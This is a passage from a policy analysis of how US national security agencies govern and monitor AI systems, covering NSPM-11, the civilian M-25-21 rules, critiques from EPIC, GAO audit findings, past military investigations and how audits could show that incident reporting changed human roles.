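| Stopping | No high-impact use without the minimum practices or a waiver | Agencies must discontinue high-impact uses that do not comply, unless they have a waiver | Not specified |

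M-25-21 also requires agencies to let people appeal where appropriate, and these appeals supply some of the error reports that intelligence agencies lack. The NSM-25 framework relied more on staff to notice mistakes.

The framework also contained the White House rule DiNapoli describes, which kept a human in the loop for the president's nuclear decisions. Congress wrote a similar principle into the 2025 defense act, so some protection remains in law.

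NSPM-11 ordered a replacement. It gave the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for national security systems, and the OMB director 90 days to issue a policy on governing AI in those systems, with reporting requirements. The White House told them to match civilian rules such as M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". A policy that followed those rules closely would restore much of the old framework. The policy was due on September 3 but was not public as of December 9. The committee restricts access to some of its policies, so it may have issued this one without publishing it.

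NSPM-11 also defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analyzing and fixing malfunctions and attacks, but the public text doesn't use the term anywhere else. The classified annex may contain the related duties. An intelligence agency analyst who finds a fault currently has no public national rule about whom to tell.

### The case for fewer procedures

The administration argues that earlier rules imposed "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI and left agencies dependent on single vendors. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents NSPM-11 as meeting surging demand while keeping systems controllable and lines of accountability clear. Slow procedures can make a system less safe. If a review takes six months and a better model comes out every two months, operators spend most of the year using software whose faults engineers have already fixed. A commander who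 sees a system every day may also understand its problems better than a board in Washington.

EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 tells agencies to respect rights without explaining how, and that it dropped concrete steps without adding comparable ones. EPIC also notes that the memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although the law also protects noncitizens in the United States. An agency that checked only for harm to citizens would miss errors that harm only noncitizens. The Center for American Progress argues in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* that Congress should put safeguards in the defense bill.

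EPIC's point about the missing framework stands for now, but it would be much weaker if the ordered policy appeared and followed M-25-21. The administration's argument is strongest against reviews before fielding. It is much weaker against monitoring afterward, because an agency that approves software faster starts with less evidence and needs to collect more while the software is in use. Making commanders accountable doesn't replace monitoring, since one commander cannot see a pattern spread across twenty bases or retrain a vendor's model.

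### What audits have found

Public audits mostly examine whether agencies follow procedures. In February 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, looked at how the Department of Homeland Security used AI for cybersecurity. The department had listed two such uses, and one turned out not to be AI. For the other, a tool that finds personal information in reports about cyber threats, the department had fully carried out four of eleven key practices. Agencies will struggle to monitor their AI tools if they do not know which tools are AI. Pentagon officials described similar lapses in the October 2026 watchdog report.

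These findings of weak procedures don't establish whether strong ones work. The Institute for Law & AI lists a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models among the notable provisions of the 2026 defense act. The framework may eventually produce better evidence if auditors can compare models before and after someone acts on an assessment.

There is some evidence that military investigations can change human roles. After the USS John S. McCain collision, the Navy surveyed its crews and announced in August 2019 that it would replace the touch-screen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones. After a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children, in August 2021, the Air Force's inspector general recommended a new human role, a separate team to challenge strike planners' assumptions. The Pentagon's 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm included such challenges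 and created specialist posts. The department reportedly cut its civilian-harm staff before the Minab strike, so roles created after an incident can disappear once it no longer gets attention.

Each of these cases followed a public disaster, and none began with routine monitoring of an AI system. They therefore provide little evidence about whether a monitoring and reporting loop would catch a gradual decline that no journalist had noticed.

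### What secrecy hides

The Pentagon does not publish the human roles it approves for each autonomous weapon, the weapons' error rates in use, or most of its incident records. Since early 2022, even its test office has kept some findings in a restricted version of its annual report. Outsiders who see no change in a human role therefore cannot tell whether monitoring and reporting failed to prompt a needed change, the original role was right, or the change is secret.

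Some secrecy is justified, since an enemy who knew that the air base's software confused two types of drone could buy drones to exploit that error. But inspectors general and GAO staff with clearances can read the full records and publish totals that would not reveal a particular weakness. Each year they could report the number of incidents, the median time from first report to decision, the number of suspensions, and the number of incidents that led to a change in software, limits or human roles.

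To show that monitoring and reporting had changed a human role, an auditor would need a series of dated records from one system. At the air base, the first would be the approved task table, which assigns the identification of delivery drones to the software. The next would be the analyst's sample with six errors in 40, the report to the central office, and a signed decision that gives the task to the watch operator and explains why. Training and duty records would show that operators had learned the task and had enough people on shift to do it. The auditor would also need system logs showing that operators were actually identifying the drones, because a crew can keep working as before after a written rule changes.

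The last record would be a second set of samples, taken after the change and checked in the same way as the first. If errors fell from 15 percent to 4 percent, the auditor would still have to check whether they fell only because the new drone had become less common. It would help to compare the base with a similar one that had not yet changed its rule.
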